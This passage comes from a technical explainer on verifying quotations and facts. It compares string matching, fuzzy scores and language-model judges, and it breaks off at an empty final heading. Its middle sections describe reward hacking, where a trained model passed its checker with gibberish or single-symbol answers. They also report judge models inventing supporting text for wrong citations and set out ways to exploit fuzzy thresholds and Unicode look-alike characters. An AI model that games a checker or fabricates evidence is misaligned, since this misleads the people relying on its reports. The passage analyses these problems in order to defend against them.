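American lawyers usually cite a court decision together with the page that supports their point. A page number that is off by a single digit can send the reader to a passage about something else. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language-model judges notice such errors. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or only the page. Each judge saw the paragraph with the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole decision if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether that text supported the point.

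The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of errors when a citation was replaced with one to an unrelated case, and 74% to 93% when it was replaced with one to another case cited in the same opinion. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong page usually concerned the same dispute, and the models often accepted this shared topic as support.

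In one example, an opinion quoted a decision as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a sentence it falsely attributed to the page. About two thirds of its explanations for the wrong-page citations it missed falsely described something as expressly stated on the page. A reviewer who trusted these explanations would have been worse off than with no explanation, because the evidence they gave for the wrong citations was invented.

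Most of the wrong-page citations included a verbatim quote. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted such a citation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so searching that page for the quote would have flagged the error.

Verma instead added instructions to the prompt to check that any quoted words were on the page, to reject the citation if they weren't, and not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic. The table shows the results for court opinions.

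| Model | Wrong pages caught | With the new instructions | Valid citations rejected | With the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 60% | 73% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 68% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 69% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 52% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 83% | 44% | 64% |

With the instructions, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more citations overall. The pattern was most extreme in GPT-4o-mini, which caught the most wrong pages in the table but rejected almost two thirds of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best trade-off. It caught 15 percentage points more errors while its false rejections rose by one point, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

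For GPT-5, the improvement was only slightly larger for citations with a quote (14 points) than for those without one (11 points). The difference should have been much larger if the model had reliably looked for the quoted words as instructed, so telling a judge to search for a string does not ensure that it does.

The search would also wrongly reject some quotations. Lawyers mark small changes with brackets, as in "[C]reditors", and omissions with ellipses, so an exact search would need rules for both. It can't check citations that paraphrase the decision.

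The labels in this test aren't perfect either. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with the expected answer 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the pages labeled "wrong" may therefore support the point, which would mean the models performed a little better than measured.

### What a judge adds to string matching, and what it loses

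The main advantage of a judge is that it can recognise the same fact in different words. For the committee sentence, a string comparison often gets this backwards:

| Change to "15 mg" | Character edits | Edit-distance score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 g | 1 | 0.985 | A thousand times the dose |
| 0.015 g | 4 | 0.941 | The same dose |
| fifteen milligrams | 15 | 0.810 | The same dose |

A judge that can convert units should reject the first version and accept the other two as paraphrases. There is good evidence that judges can handle numbers written as words. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 81% of true claims when the number was written out, compared with 78% of unaltered ones. The tests by Aarnes and Setty don't show whether a judge would handle milligrams and grams as reliably.

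A judge can also tolerate damaged text, and will probably read "15 rng" as 15 mg, which an exact match can't do. But this tolerance has no clear limit. A model that corrects a scanning error may also ignore a minus sign, supply a number that the claim left out, or accept a quote that is nowhere on the page. An exact search does none of these things, and a fuzzy match at least allows only a fixed number of edits.

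False rejects are the other major problem. In the earlier hospital example, 200 of 10,000 quotations had a wrong digit, and a false accept counted 20 times as much as a false reject. GPT-5.4 Pro missed roughly 10% of random numbers and rejected roughly 22% of true claims. A judge with those error rates in the hospital example would accept 20 wrong digits and reject about 2,150 faithful quotations. Its weighted error total would be about 2,550, which is lower than the 4,000 for a loose fuzzy match but far higher than the 49 for a rule that flags one digit in place of another.

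The comparison puts the judge at somewhat of a disadvantage, because checking a short quotation is easier than checking a news claim against several hundred words of evidence. Newer judges may also do better. The most recent models in the number and citation tests were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than Claude Opus 5.5, which handled selective quotation so well in *Beyond Risk Cues*. But GPT-5.4 Pro caught hardly more changed numbers than GPT-5 had, so a developer shouldn't assume without testing that a newer model fixes the problem. A paraphrase may have no matching string to compare, so the digit rule is no use there and some kind of judge is still necessary.

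## How can the tolerance of a check be exploited on purpose?

Scanning errors can fall on any character, and most leave the meaning intact, but someone who wants a false quotation accepted can choose changes that alter it. An error allowance that is reasonable for scanning errors may therefore be far too generous for deliberate changes. Training a language model to pass a check can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because training makes whatever passes more common.

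### Spending the error allowance

At a threshold of 0.9, a 300-character passage can contain up to 30 edits and still pass. Suppose the passage consists of the committee sentence and 234 characters of other text from the minutes, all quoted correctly. Dropping "not", changing 15 mg to 75 mg and changing 12 March to 21 March takes seven edits. In the altered quotation, the committee approved a different dose before a different date. The quotation scores 1 − 7/300, or 0.977, so it passes and could contain another 23 edits.

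Scanning would almost never do this. If it made 30 errors at random places in the passage, it would damage a digit of the dose about 19% of the time. If one in eight damaged digits comes out as a different digit, as assumed earlier, it would produce a wrong dose about 2.5% of the time. Losing exactly the word "not" would take four neighbouring errors, all of them deletions.

The altered sentence alone would fail, because seven edits in 66 characters give a score of 0.894. Adding one three-letter word from the next sentence of the minutes brings the quotation to 70 characters, which is enough to pass. An attacker can raise the score of a quotation containing any false detail by including more true text around it. If the check covers only marked quotations, the attacker can also put the false detail outside the quotation marks, as the debaters could with their paraphrases.

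### Attacks on fact-checking models

A fact-checking model has no stated error allowance, so an attacker must find by trial and error which changes affect its verdict. Most published attacks try to change the verdict without changing what the claim means, whereas in the tests by Aarnes and Setty the new numbers made true claims false. Someone spreading a false claim would want an attack that preserves meaning, because the claim has to stay readable and keep its message.

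Much of this research uses FEVER, a collection of 185,000 claims with evidence from Wikipedia. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) describes the early attacks on systems built for it. In 2019, Thorne and colleagues altered claims with rewording rules, with rules that exploited common patterns in FEVER claims, and with a paraphrasing model. In 2020, Hidey and colleagues wrote 1,000 difficult examples, some with altered dates. The same year, Atanasova and colleagues searched for short strings that could change a model's verdict when added to a claim.

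An attack can look successful just because it mislabels the altered claims. If a program changes a date but keeps the label "supported", a model that correctly rejects the altered claim will be marked wrong. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019) therefore introduced scores that account for whether the altered claims are correct, and applied them to six FEVER systems.

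Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility Assessment*, report on a competition in which six teams attacked three small text classifiers. One of the five tasks used about 400 FEVER claims with their evidence. The organisers scored each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

- 1 if the classifier's verdict changed, and 0 if it didn't;
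- the similarity in meaning to the original, as estimated by a language model called BLEURT;
- the edit-distance similarity to the original.

The third number is the kind of score a fuzzy match uses. A team that changed the verdict with a single-character edit to a 66-character claim would score 0.985 on this measure, so the competition favoured changes that a fuzzy match would also accept. The teams' attacks did substantially better than earlier ones.

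The organisers also had people judge 600 of the successful attacks on fact-checking, 100 from each team, on whether they preserved the meaning. One team replaced characters with look-alikes, such as "l" with 1. It came last by the automatic score, probably because the unusual characters confused BLEURT as well as the classifiers, but the human judges rated it highly for preserving the meaning. Another team replaced words with a language model's suggestions, which often changed the verdict but didn't preserve the meaning. The automatic ranking is therefore a poor guide to which attacks would fool a reader.

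A persistent attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program, XARELLO, to adapt to each classifier's weaknesses. Its altered texts were better than those from earlier methods, and it needed fewer attempts. Limiting how often one user can submit a text would make such attacks harder.

Mamta and Cocarascu tested BERT and three newer models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They altered FEVER claims in 16 ways and left the evidence unchanged. Some changes were typing errors, such as "Liknedin" for LinkedIn. Others turned numbers into words, replaced letters with digits ("M3xican"), or added "and true is true" three times at the end of the claim. The models were not robust even to simple changes like these.

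Their success rate counts every wrong verdict on an altered claim, including false rejects, but an attacker with a false claim needs a false accept. One of the changes, random word order, can also alter the meaning, for example by swapping the 15 and the 12 in the committee sentence. All the language models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest judges would handle the same typing errors.

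Attacks have since become harder to spot. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) describes a shift from changing individual words to having language models rewrite whole claims fluently. An attacker may instead alter the evidence, which *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) treats as a separate kind of attack. By editing the web page that a checker uses as its source, an attacker can make a false quotation match the source exactly.

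### Look-alike and invisible characters

Many Unicode characters look the same on screen but are different to a program. A Cyrillic "о" can replace a Latin "o", and a zero-width space can sit invisibly inside a word. Without normalisation, an exact check rejects any quotation that contains such a character, even if a reader sees nothing wrong. Someone could put invisible characters into a web page so that faithful quotations typed from it fail, or into a copied text so that a search for copies misses it, but they couldn't use this method to get a false quotation accepted.

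A fuzzy match accepts a few such characters, which creates a different problem. Suppose a false quotation of the committee sentence gives the dose as "15O mg", with a capital letter O after the 15. A reader sees 150 mg, ten times the correct dose. The program finds one inserted letter and calculates a score of 0.985. The rule that flags one digit replaced by another would miss this too, because both original digits are still there.

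A program can convert look-alike characters to one character before it compares the texts. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of these characters for security purposes, and Mamta and Cocarascu used it to make some of their altered claims. If the program treats the letter O as a zero, "15O" becomes 150 and no longer resembles a scanning error. But every conversion can also hide a real difference. If the program treats "l" as 1, "5l" (five litres) matches 51.

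Deleting every character outside the basic English set is a cruder solution. It removes zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters, but it also turns 15 µg into 15 g. A quotation with a million times the correct dose would then match the source exactly.

Deleting only the invisible characters can also be exploited, because some of them change the order in which text appears. Unicode has control characters that force a stretch of text to run from right to left. If an attacker puts them around the "12" in the committee sentence, many programs will display "21 March". A checker that deletes the control characters before comparing will find a perfect match, while the reader sees the wrong date. To prevent this, the checker should show the reader the text it compared.

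### Training a model against a check

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. If the program wrongly accepts some kind of answer, training can make that kind more common, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used mathematical questions to study how a check's tolerance can be exploited. They checked a model's answer against the known one either with hand-written rules or by asking a language model whether the two were equivalent. The choice is much like the one between a strict string comparison and a language-model judge.

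More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest set of questions. Such rules may fail, for instance, to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". False rejects were more common with stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote their answers in more varied ways.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different checks. Some combined rules with a language model, which evaluated only the answers that the rules had rejected.

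| Check used in training | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and a general language model | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model after training as a checker | 55.6 |

Adding the general model raised the average by 2.3 points, so some tolerance helped. Training that model to check answers should have helped further. In an ordinary test on answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones after training, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

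During the training of Qwen2.5-7B, however, the rewards from this improved checker rose sharply after about 450 rounds, and the share of answers that GPT-4o graded as correct later fell steeply. Qwen2.5-7B had begun to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted these answers. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the training run, so it doesn't reflect the later drop.

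Huang and colleagues next tried such tricks directly on a range of checkers, using 471 questions. The table shows how often each checker accepted a meaningless answer.

| Checker | Empty symbols | Gibberish | An opening such as "I know the answer is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model used above (1.5 billion parameters) | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Same model after training as a checker | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
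| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The general model was about as easy to fool as its trained version and accepted gibberish twice as often, but its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find the general model's faults. A check that works in one training run may therefore fail when a stronger model is trained against it.

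Larger models tended to be harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 18.9% of the empty symbols. The much smaller xVerify-3B did best. It gives a verdict without writing its reasoning first, which leaves an attacker less text to influence. When the researchers used xVerify-3B in training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. A tolerant check can therefore be safe to train against, but its accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show whether it is.

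Later work found the same problem in other settings. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which average reward rises while correctness falls, and reports observing this in a language model. Correcting the training with audits of the answers reversed the trend. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examines seven common flaws in checkers, including tolerance of errors in extracted text. It reports that a model learned to pad its output, and that the padding was not visible in an overall F1 score.

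*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) exploited realistic faults in programs that check mathematics, computer code and structured commands, and obtained high rewards for mostly incorrect answers. It recommends testing a checker with many deliberately odd inputs before training. Developers should also compare a permissive version with a stricter one and inspect the cases where they disagree. For a quotation check, these would be the quotes that pass at 0.9 but fail an exact match.

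A fuzzy quotation check would have this kind of fault if it were used as a reward. At a threshold of 0.9, the committee sentence gets the same reward with 75 mg as with 15 mg, so the check doesn't train the model to prefer the right dose. If another part of the reward favours answers that sound decisive, dropping a "not" could even increase the total reward. With clean text, an exact match avoids this, and the model can learn to copy accurately.

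### When the aim is to avoid a match

By contrast, someone hiding copied text wants the search to miss it. An exact search misses a copied paragraph if a single comma has changed, so the search needs tolerance to find it.

Language models often make such small changes by themselves. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how likely models are to reproduce text from their training data. They gave a model 50 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly, and the probability that it would do so with up to five token edits, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.9.

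There are too many near-copies to check them all, so the method extends the 20 most probable continuations one token at a time, then adds up the probabilities of those that end within five edits of the original. The total is a lower bound because the search may miss some near-copies.

Llama 2 70B had a probability of 0.0007 of reproducing one passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, and at least 0.41 of reproducing it with at most five edits. In 1,000 attempts, a search for exact copies would find fewer than one on average, although about 400 outputs would be near-copies. The differences were mainly in punctuation, such as an added comma after "parrot".

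In another case, the copy of *The Great Gatsby* used in training had "whe Daisy" where the novel has "when Daisy". The model usually corrected the error, so its probability of an exact match was zero, but its probability of a near-copy was 0.86. Across the novel, 1,606 of 13,390 overlapping passages counted as memorised only when the comparison allowed edits. The effect was smaller on Wikipedia, where allowing edits raised the share of passages counted as memorised by OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

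The tolerance caused no false alarms in a test on 10,457 passages from a book published after the Llama models' training. A match within five edits over 50 tokens is very unlikely to happen by chance. Five edits are more than enough to change a dose, a date and a "not", but that hardly matters when checking for copying, because a page with a wrong number has still been copied.

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, used fuzzy matching because, under European law, a slightly altered copy can still infringe copyright if it gives the same overall impression. Their program compares whole words and allows a word to differ if the two words before it match. It counts a reproduction as a possible infringement if it is longer than 160 characters, a limit borrowed from a German law on user uploads.

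Under this word rule, the committee sentence would still match if its "not" were removed and it were given a wrong dose and a wrong date. That match is correct when searching for copies but wrong when checking quotations. Someone could also exploit the limit of the tolerance by changing two neighbouring words in every 150 characters of a copied page, which would break it into matches too short to count.

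Tolerance helps an adversary who wants a match, but an exact check is easier to evade. A developer who needs to guard against both problems should therefore use a different setting for each. OpenNovelty, which compares conference papers with earlier research, applies one procedure with a threshold of 0.6 to both quotations and suspected copying. The tolerance helps it find passages in which an author has changed a few words to hide copying, but it also allows an altered quotation to count as proof that somebody else had the idea first.

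## Can a check forgive noise and still be strict about facts?

A check can tolerate noise and still be strict about facts if it accounts for what changed as well as how much. A program can compare numbers and negations separately, weight edits by their likely cause, or score errors by the harm they do. It can also copy the source's words itself, or pass doubtful cases to a person. Each of these designs misses some kind of change, so developers often need more than one.

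### Find the passage first, then compare the facts

Fuzzy matching is good at finding where a quotation came from, but bad at deciding whether the quotation is right. A program can separate the two jobs:

1. Find the stretch of source closest to the candidate, using a generous error allowance.
2. Trace the shortest path back through the edit-distance table and list the words that differ.
3. Label each difference as a number, unit, date, negation, name or ordinary word.
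4. Require the facts to be equal, but allow a few character edits in ordinary words.

The table applies these steps to the committee sentence and to some other harmless changes.

| Source | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 75 mg | Rejects, because the numbers differ |
| 12 March | 21 March | Rejects, because the dates differ |
| did not approve | did approve | Rejects, because a negation is missing |
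| committee | cornmittee | Accepts two edits in an ordinary word |
| mg | rng | Depends on the rule for damaged units |
| before | bef0re | Depends on how the program recognises numbers |
| 1,250 | 1250 | Accepts, because the values are equal |
| 15 | fifteen | Accepts, if the program can read number words |
| 15 mg | 0.015 g | Accepts, if the program can convert units |

This design catches all three false versions, but it may also reject the harmless scan. If units must match exactly, "rng" fails. A better rule rejects a change from one real unit to another, such as mg to g, but treats "rng" as scan damage because no such unit exists. Similarly, a program that looks for digits anywhere will find a zero in "bef0re", so it should look for numbers only in words that start with a digit, a currency sign or a minus sign.

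A check that compares values instead of characters has to account for how people write numbers. In much of Europe, 1,250 means one and a quarter. "One" is a number in "one tablet" but not in "one of the members objected", and "May" can be a month or a verb. Exact conversions such as milligrams to grams are easy, but a faithful report may give 5 miles as 8 km, which is correct only after rounding.

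*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a system that compares numbers written by a language model with trusted values. The developer can require the values to be identical, or allow rounding, a change of scale such as K for thousand, or a small difference if the text includes a word such as "about". These rules are much easier to inspect than a similarity score, but they can still accept wrong numbers. The rounding rule rounds both numbers, so at whole-number precision it accepts 14.6 for 15.4. The scale rule only checks whether some permitted scale makes the numbers equal, so 15 could match 15,000 unless the program also checks that the text contains "K" or "thousand".

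The rule for ordinary words is the weakest part of the design. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) differ by two edits, the same as "committee" and "cornmittee". The program should look up the changed word in a dictionary and flag it if it is a real word, because a non-word is probably just scanning damage. But scanning sometimes turns one real word into another, such as "modern" into "modem", so the dictionary check adds some false rejects.

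A list of negations has similar gaps. It can include "not", "no", "never" and "without" and still miss a change from "refused to approve" to "agreed to approve", which reverses the committee's decision. Changing "may" to "must" or "before" to "after" also changes a fact. A developer can add these words to the list, but no list will cover every such word.

### Weight edits by their likely cause

Plain edit distance counts every edit equally. A weighted version could give a weight of 0.1 to "rn" in place of "m" or a zero in place of "o", but a weight of 5 to a 7 in place of a 1. With these invented weights, the scan variant has a distance of 0.3 and the wrong dose has a distance of 5, so a limit of 1 accepts only the scan variant. *A New String Edit Distance and Applications* (2022) explains that changing the weights doesn't require changing the algorithm.

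However, the program uses the edits with the lowest total penalty, so it may avoid the heavily penalized replacement. If deletions and insertions each carry a penalty of 1, it can delete the digit 1 and insert a 7 for a total penalty of 2. The developer therefore has to raise the penalties for deleting and inserting digits as well.

The standard calculation also handles only one character at a time. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) notes that many scanning errors involve groups of characters, such as "ri" read as "n" or "m" read as "iii". To treat "rn" for "m" as one error, the program needs an extra option in each cell of the edit-distance table:

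D(i−2, j−1) + w

This option applies when the candidate ends in "rn" and the source ends in "m", and w is the weight for that error.

Developers can set the weights by hand or estimate them from data:

- *A categorical error sensitivity index (ISEC)* (2026), which deals with manual data entry, suggests lower costs for neighbouring keys and for pairs such as 0 and O. This suits typing errors in ordinary words, but it could hide a changed product code.
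- *Neural String Edit Distance* (2021) describes a method that Ristad and Yianilos published in 1998. It treats edits as random events and learns their probabilities from pairs of matching strings. The program starts with rough probabilities, uses them to estimate how often each edit occurred, and recalculates the probabilities from those counts.
- *Mask TextSpotter* (2019), a system that reads text in photographs, bases the costs on the probabilities it calculated for each character. The cost can therefore reflect how clear that particular letter was.

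A natural way to turn a probability p into a weight is −log p, which gives rarer errors larger weights. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) shows that part of its model is equivalent to a distance with such weights. But adding up these weights doesn't solve the committee example. Suppose a scanner reads 1 in 100 m's as "rn", 1 in 200 o's as a zero and 1 in 1,000 ones as a 7. With natural logarithms, the scan variant has a total weight of 4.6 + 4.6 + 5.3 = 14.5, while the wrong dose has a weight of only 6.9.

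The sum measures how unlikely the scanning errors are, and three common errors together can be less likely than one rare one. The program also needs to consider how likely the same differences would be if somebody had altered the quotation. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(differences | altered) / P(differences | faithful)

A check can ignore "rn" in place of "m" because scanning makes this error equally often in faithful and altered quotations, so it isn't evidence that the writer changed the text. A wrong digit can be evidence of a change, because writers alter digits too, so the check should still count it as a mismatch.

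In the earlier hospital example, 200 of 10,000 quotations had one wrong digit out of four. If all wrong digits are equally likely, an altered quotation has a 1 in 36 chance of reading 75 instead of 15. Dividing 1/36 by the scanner's rate for the same error gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying that ratio by the odds before the comparison, 200 to 9,800, gives the odds that the quotation is altered. As before, the program should flag any quotation with more than a 4.8% chance of being altered.

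| How often the scanner makes this error | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the quotation is altered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,200 | 200 | 80% | Flag |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 36% | Flag |
| 1 in 50 | 1.4 | 2.8% | Accept |

The first row uses the average rate from the hospital example and gives the same 80% as before. The last row shows how the design can fail. If a scanner often confuses two digits, almost every mismatch between them is a scanning error, so the program also accepts the few wrong doses. It would be better to check the page image, since a scanner that misreads 1 in 50 of those digits isn't a good source for doses.

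The weights also have to suit the OCR program, because different programs confuse different characters. They help little when a vision-language model replaces one country's name with another, because similar letters don't explain those errors.

There is little evidence that weighting works well in practice. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) tried weights based on a table of common confusions and found no improvement over plain edit distance. That study tested search in badly scanned documents, where the aim is to find the right word, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for checking facts.

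### Compare the sets of numbers

A program can also ignore the wording and compare only the numbers. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) include such a comparison in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their method checks answers that a language model has written from retrieved documents. It picks out names, numbers and noun phrases from the answer, finds the most relevant passage for each and calculates several scores. One of them is the overlap between the numbers in the two texts:

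overlap = (numbers in both texts) / (numbers in either text)

The committee sentence contains 15, 12 and 2024, while the wrong-dose version contains 75, 12 and 2024. They share two of four distinct numbers, so the overlap is 0.5, a much clearer sign of the error than the edit-distance score of 0.985. The version with the wrong date also has an overlap of 0.5.

The overlap compares only the numbers, so the version without "not" scores a perfect 1. So does a version that swaps the 15 and the 12, because a set has no order. A short faithful extract can also score badly. "15 mg dose" has only one of the source's three numbers, so its overlap is 1/3, lower than that of the false sentence. A developer can fix this by requiring every number in the candidate to appear in the passage, but not the reverse. But then 75 mg passes if the passage mentions that dose anywhere.

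Combining the overlap with other scores can weaken it again. Leaving out a small bonus for passages that contain key terms from the question, Jia and colleagues calculate support as a weighted average:

support = a × similar wording + b × similar meaning + c × number overlap

By default, wording, meaning and overlap have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for numbers, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for named entities such as people and places. If the sentence with the wrong dose scores 0.98 for both wording and meaning, its support is 0.74 with the number weights and 0.93 with the named-entity weights. The error halves the overlap, but this lowers support by only 0.05 with the named-entity weights.

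The method has two safeguards against this. It scores short phrases instead of whole sentences, so "75 mg" gets less credit for the correct words around it. It also has a contradiction flag that subtracts 1 from the support score by default. This second safeguard depends heavily on the simple patterns that trigger the flag. If the program detects the conflict between 75 and 15, the score drops from 0.74 to −0.26; otherwise it stays at 0.74.

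The method also recalculates the support after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the strongest passage, and treats a large drop as a sign of a chance match. This could cause false rejects, because a dose that appears only once in the minutes would lose most of its support when the method removes that passage.

Jia and colleagues used these scores to train language models to mark unsupported items in an answer. Their best model, based on LLaMA2-13B, had an average AUC of 0.876 on three collections of answers, compared with 0.842 for the best of 11 other methods. The AUC fell to 0.836 without the component that compares numbers and looks for conflicts, and to 0.820 without the test of small changes. The study didn't measure how often the method catches a single changed digit. On one of the collections, the model was better at recognising faulty answers (AUC 0.879) than at finding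 the unsupported items in them (0.783).

In one example, a model had to say which of two mountains was taller. The source gives 7,821 m for Masherbrum and 7,823 m for Khunyang Chhish. The answer repeats both heights correctly but says that Masherbrum is taller. The trained model flagged the error, but a comparison of the numbers alone would find a perfect match.

### Score errors by severity

The length of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does, so a developer can instead set a penalty for each kind of error. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that extract text, tables, charts and forms from documents. It compares each program's output with a correct version of the page, which poses much the same problem as a faithfulness check. Its creators work at LlamaIndex, which sells document-parsing software and whose own product ranks first on the benchmark.

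The researchers began by deciding how far each kind of error should lower a score out of 100.

| Severity | Examples | Required drop |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A wrong digit, a flipped negation, a date with day and month swapped | At least 10 points |
| Major | A missing value whose label is still there | At least 5 points |
| Minor | A spelling mistake | 1 to 25 points |
| Benign | Curly quotation marks, a table in different markup | None |

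The researchers then turned these decisions into tests. Each test makes one kind of change to a correct output and sets how far the score must drop. For instance, if a form gives $4,200 and the altered output gives $4,700, the score must fall by at least 10 points. The tests cover 240 kinds of error and 90 benign variations. The researchers left 24 of the error types ungraded because their severity depends too much on how the output is used.

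A coding agent revised the scoring program to meet these targets. The researchers reviewed each revision and kept it if it brought the scores closer to the targets overall, broke no scenario that already passed and didn't just fit one case. One test inserted a decimal point into a table, for example turning 35 into 3.5. The program had treated some of these changes as rewording, so it penalised them too little. After a revision, the share of the 45 tested tables that met the 10-point target rose from 56% to 98%.

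For ordinary text, the program first matches the words of the two versions, even if a paragraph has moved. It then checks numbers, identifiers, units, currency signs and negations more closely. This is close to the design that finds the passage and then compares the facts, but the program produces a score instead of a verdict.

The final score is the lower of two numbers. A content score measures how much of the page the output got right, and a *severity cap* limits the result if there are serious errors. For a page with C critical, M major and m minor errors, the cap is:

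cap = 1 − 0.10 × C − 0.05 × M − (0.01 × m, up to 0.15)

The cap can't fall below zero. On long pages, critical and major errors after the first of each kind lower it by less. Five wrong numbers lower the cap to 50 points on a page of 300 words and symbols, and to 76.7 on a page of 1,200. But the first wrong number always lowers the cap by the full 10 points, so its effect doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, as it would in an average.

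In a short insurance notice, changing "30 days" to "60 days" capped the score at 90, but the content score was only 83.2, so that became the final score. Harmless formatting changes left the score at 100.

Older metrics fall far too little in response to the same kinds of error. The table shows how much a single error would lower word accuracy (1 minus the word error rate) and character accuracy (1 minus the character error rate) on a page of 500 words and 3,000 characters.

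| Error | Required drop | Word accuracy | Character accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | At least 10 points | 0.2 points | 0.03 points |
| "not" dropped | At least 10 points | 0.2 points | 0.13 points |
| March 4 changed to April 3 | At least 10 points | 0.4 points | 0.17 points |
| One letter wrong in an ordinary word | 1 to 25 points | 0.2 points | 0.03 points |

A wrong digit lowers a fuzzy-match score no more than a typing error does. Doulcet and colleagues found this weakness in the text score of their earlier benchmark. On a page from a company's annual report, that score deducted half a point each for a misspelled word and a wrong share of revenue. The earlier table score gave 98.7 to a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers.

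The researchers scored each metric on how well it matched their policy. A perfect score is 100, and scores can be negative because penalising harmless variations counts as much as missing all three levels of error combined. In a comparison of 31 text metrics on two sample pages, the new metric scored 95, word accuracy −8 and character accuracy −51. In the main test, on 100 pages of text, the new metric scored 88.5 and the best older one 29.5. The new metric penalised at most 3.4% of the harmless variations in any category. For tables, it penalised none, while the earlier table score penalised 80%.

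These results probably overstate how well the metric would do on new errors, because the researchers tested it on the same scenarios they used to develop it. The comparison also favours the new metric because the older ones weren't designed to follow this policy. Still, the results show that a program can meet detailed requirements about harmless and harmful changes at the same time, which a plain similarity score can't.

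The policy reflects the researchers' judgement, and it varies with the kind of document. Removing the comma from 1,250 counts as benign in a form but as a minor error in ordinary text or a table. Under the policy, a missing value is only half as serious as a wrong one, and a hospital might disagree. Users can change the penalties without running the document parsers again, because the program records the errors separately.

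For a faithfulness check, the list of errors is more useful than the total score. On a long page, one wrong number lowers the cap to 90 points, but fifteen spelling mistakes lower it to 85, so any threshold low enough to accept the harmless mistakes would again accept the wrong number too. A developer can avoid this by rejecting any candidate with a critical error, whatever its score.

Doulcet and colleagues also tried a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave it a page and two outputs and asked it to choose the better one. It usually preferred a correct output to one with an error. But when both had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. It also often preferred one of two outputs that differed only in a harmless way. The test used only one page for each kind of error and an untuned prompt, so a better judge or prompt might do well.

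### Let a program copy the words

If a language model never writes the quotation, nobody has to check whether it copied the words correctly. Willison (2024), in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a technique that Matt Yeung developed for healthcare. Each retrieved passage has a unique reference. The model includes the reference in its answer, and an ordinary database lookup inserts the passage. The inserted text appears in a different style from the model's own words.

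With this method, the model can't turn 15 mg into 75 mg inside a quotation, and the check needs no similarity threshold. A citation interface can do the same by having the model return only the numbers of the sentences to quote. The program still has to check that each reference exists, because a model may cite passage 7 when the search returned only five passages.

If the model can start and end a quotation anywhere, it can begin just after "did not" and reverse the source's meaning. Limiting it to whole pages prevents this, but readers then have to find the relevant sentence themselves. Whole sentences are a reasonable compromise, though a sentence can still mislead without the one that follows it.

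Willison points out that the model may still choose a misleading quote or invent details in the text around it. A separate check therefore has to compare the model's own claims with the source.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers* extends part of this protection to the model's own sentences. The model has to tag each number with a link to a trusted value, and a program checks the number against that value. A number without a tag can still appear in the answer, but the program never marks it as verified, so readers can see which numbers have been checked. A tag could still point to the wrong value, such as the dose for another drug.

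Copying also reproduces any OCR errors in the checker's source text, so the database should keep a link to the page image. The technique can't check existing text, such as a lawyer's brief or Rosenbaum's book, because the writer has already typed the quotations.

### Send near matches to a person

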